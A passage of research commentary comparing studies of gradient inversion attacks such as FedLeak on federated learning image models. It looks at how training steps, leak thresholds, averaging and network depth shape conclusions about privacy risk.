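The studies disagree partly because they use different training settings. Fan and colleagues' clients took 12 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, which barely moves the weights, so the update is close to one gradient over 192 images. Wang, Hugh and Li's production clients take about 80 steps with a learning rate 100 times higher, which moves the weights much further. Neither FedLeak's results nor the sceptics' show whether FedLeak would work in that production setting. Ghosh and Bhattacharya's attack still worked after 250 steps, so the number of steps alone is not a reliable safeguard.

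The two studies also use different standards for a leak. In an additional test, Du and colleagues counted an image as leaked only if its PSNR was above 18 dB and its LPIPS below 0.1. FedLeak's average reconstruction after 12 steps had a PSNR of 13.6 dB and an LPIPS of 0.34, so it would not count as a leak by that standard, although people matched a fifth of the images to the originals. The LPIPS limit may not transfer between the studies, because one used small images and the other used large ones.

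Averages can also understate the risk to the most exposed images. Du and colleagues defend using averages because images in the same batch are usually reconstructed about equally well. But in CIFAR-10 batches of 20, gradient matching recovered only 4% of the images, while it recovered the most exposed image in 47.5% of cases when the attacker had ten attempts. The rate for the most exposed image should matter more to a hospital that must protect every patient. In batches of 50, both rates fell to zero.

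A stronger attack can even reverse a finding. Guo and colleagues found that Inverting Gradients did worse on deeper residual networks, while FedLeak did better, gaining 1.2 dB at a batch size of 32 when the network grew from 10 to 34 layers. A deeper network gives the attacker more equations but makes the search harder, so a client that chose one for privacy would be relying on the attacker to search poorly.
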